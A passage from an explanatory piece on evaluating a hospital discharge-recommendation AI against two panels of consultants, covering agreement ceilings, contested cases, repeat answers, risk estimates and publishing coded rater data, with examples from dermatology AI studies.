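The lower end of each ceiling is how often Panel 1's majority answer matches a Panel 2 consultant's answer. The best possible system would do at least that well on average. The upper end is the average share of Panel 2 consultants who give their panel's majority answer, which tends to be too high for a panel this small. The two panels therefore give the developers a range without their needing to know how the whole profession would vote. The developers should add confidence intervals that account for the choice of both consultants and patients.

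The overall score of 79% is also how often two consultants would agree with each other, so the system would look interchangeable with a consultant. But on the most contested cases it does little better than a coin, and those are the cases where the consultants' values should matter most. A single overall figure can also hide the opposite weakness. In one of the two sets of skin cases that Rikhye et al. (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, analysed, the AI was only about two points less accurate than dermatologists overall. It was ten points behind on cases where a panel of three agreed unanimously, level where two of the three agreed, and slightly ahead where all three disagreed. (In the other set, it was behind at every level of agreement.)

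The repeated answers help the hospital decide what to do about the 57 contested cases. If the consultants repeat their answers 90% of the time, most of them have a settled view, and the hospital could try a separate model for each. If they repeat them only 55% of the time, there is little for any system to learn, and the low score is not a reason to reject this system.

If the views are settled, the consultants' risk estimates may explain the split. Suppose those who would keep a patient put the chance of a return at 10%, and those who would discharge the patient put it at 3%. The two groups may have the same values and disagree only about the risk, and better evidence could resolve that disagreement. If both groups estimate 4%, they are more likely to be applying different thresholds. The developers can also compare the estimates with what happened to the patients who were discharged. But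 at a rate of 4%, 300 patients would produce only about 12 returns, too few to show which consultants judge risk best.

The acceptability answers determine which mismatches matter. If most of the consultants who would discharge a patient also consider another night acceptable, recommending that night is not an error. The developers should count a recommendation as a clear error only if both panels' majorities reject it and most consultants call it unacceptable. With this mix of cases, the two majorities would agree on about 87% of patients. For the other 13%, a system that matched one panel would contradict the other.

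Finally, the hospital should publish every consultant's answers, with a code in place of each name, so that other researchers can rerun the analysis with a different target. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) set out to compare AI models with individual dermatologists, but the public dataset had merged three dermatologists' diagnoses for each case into one list, without codes. The study could use only 78 of the 318 cases, and these were unrepresentative because the dermatologists had been less confident about them than about the other 240.
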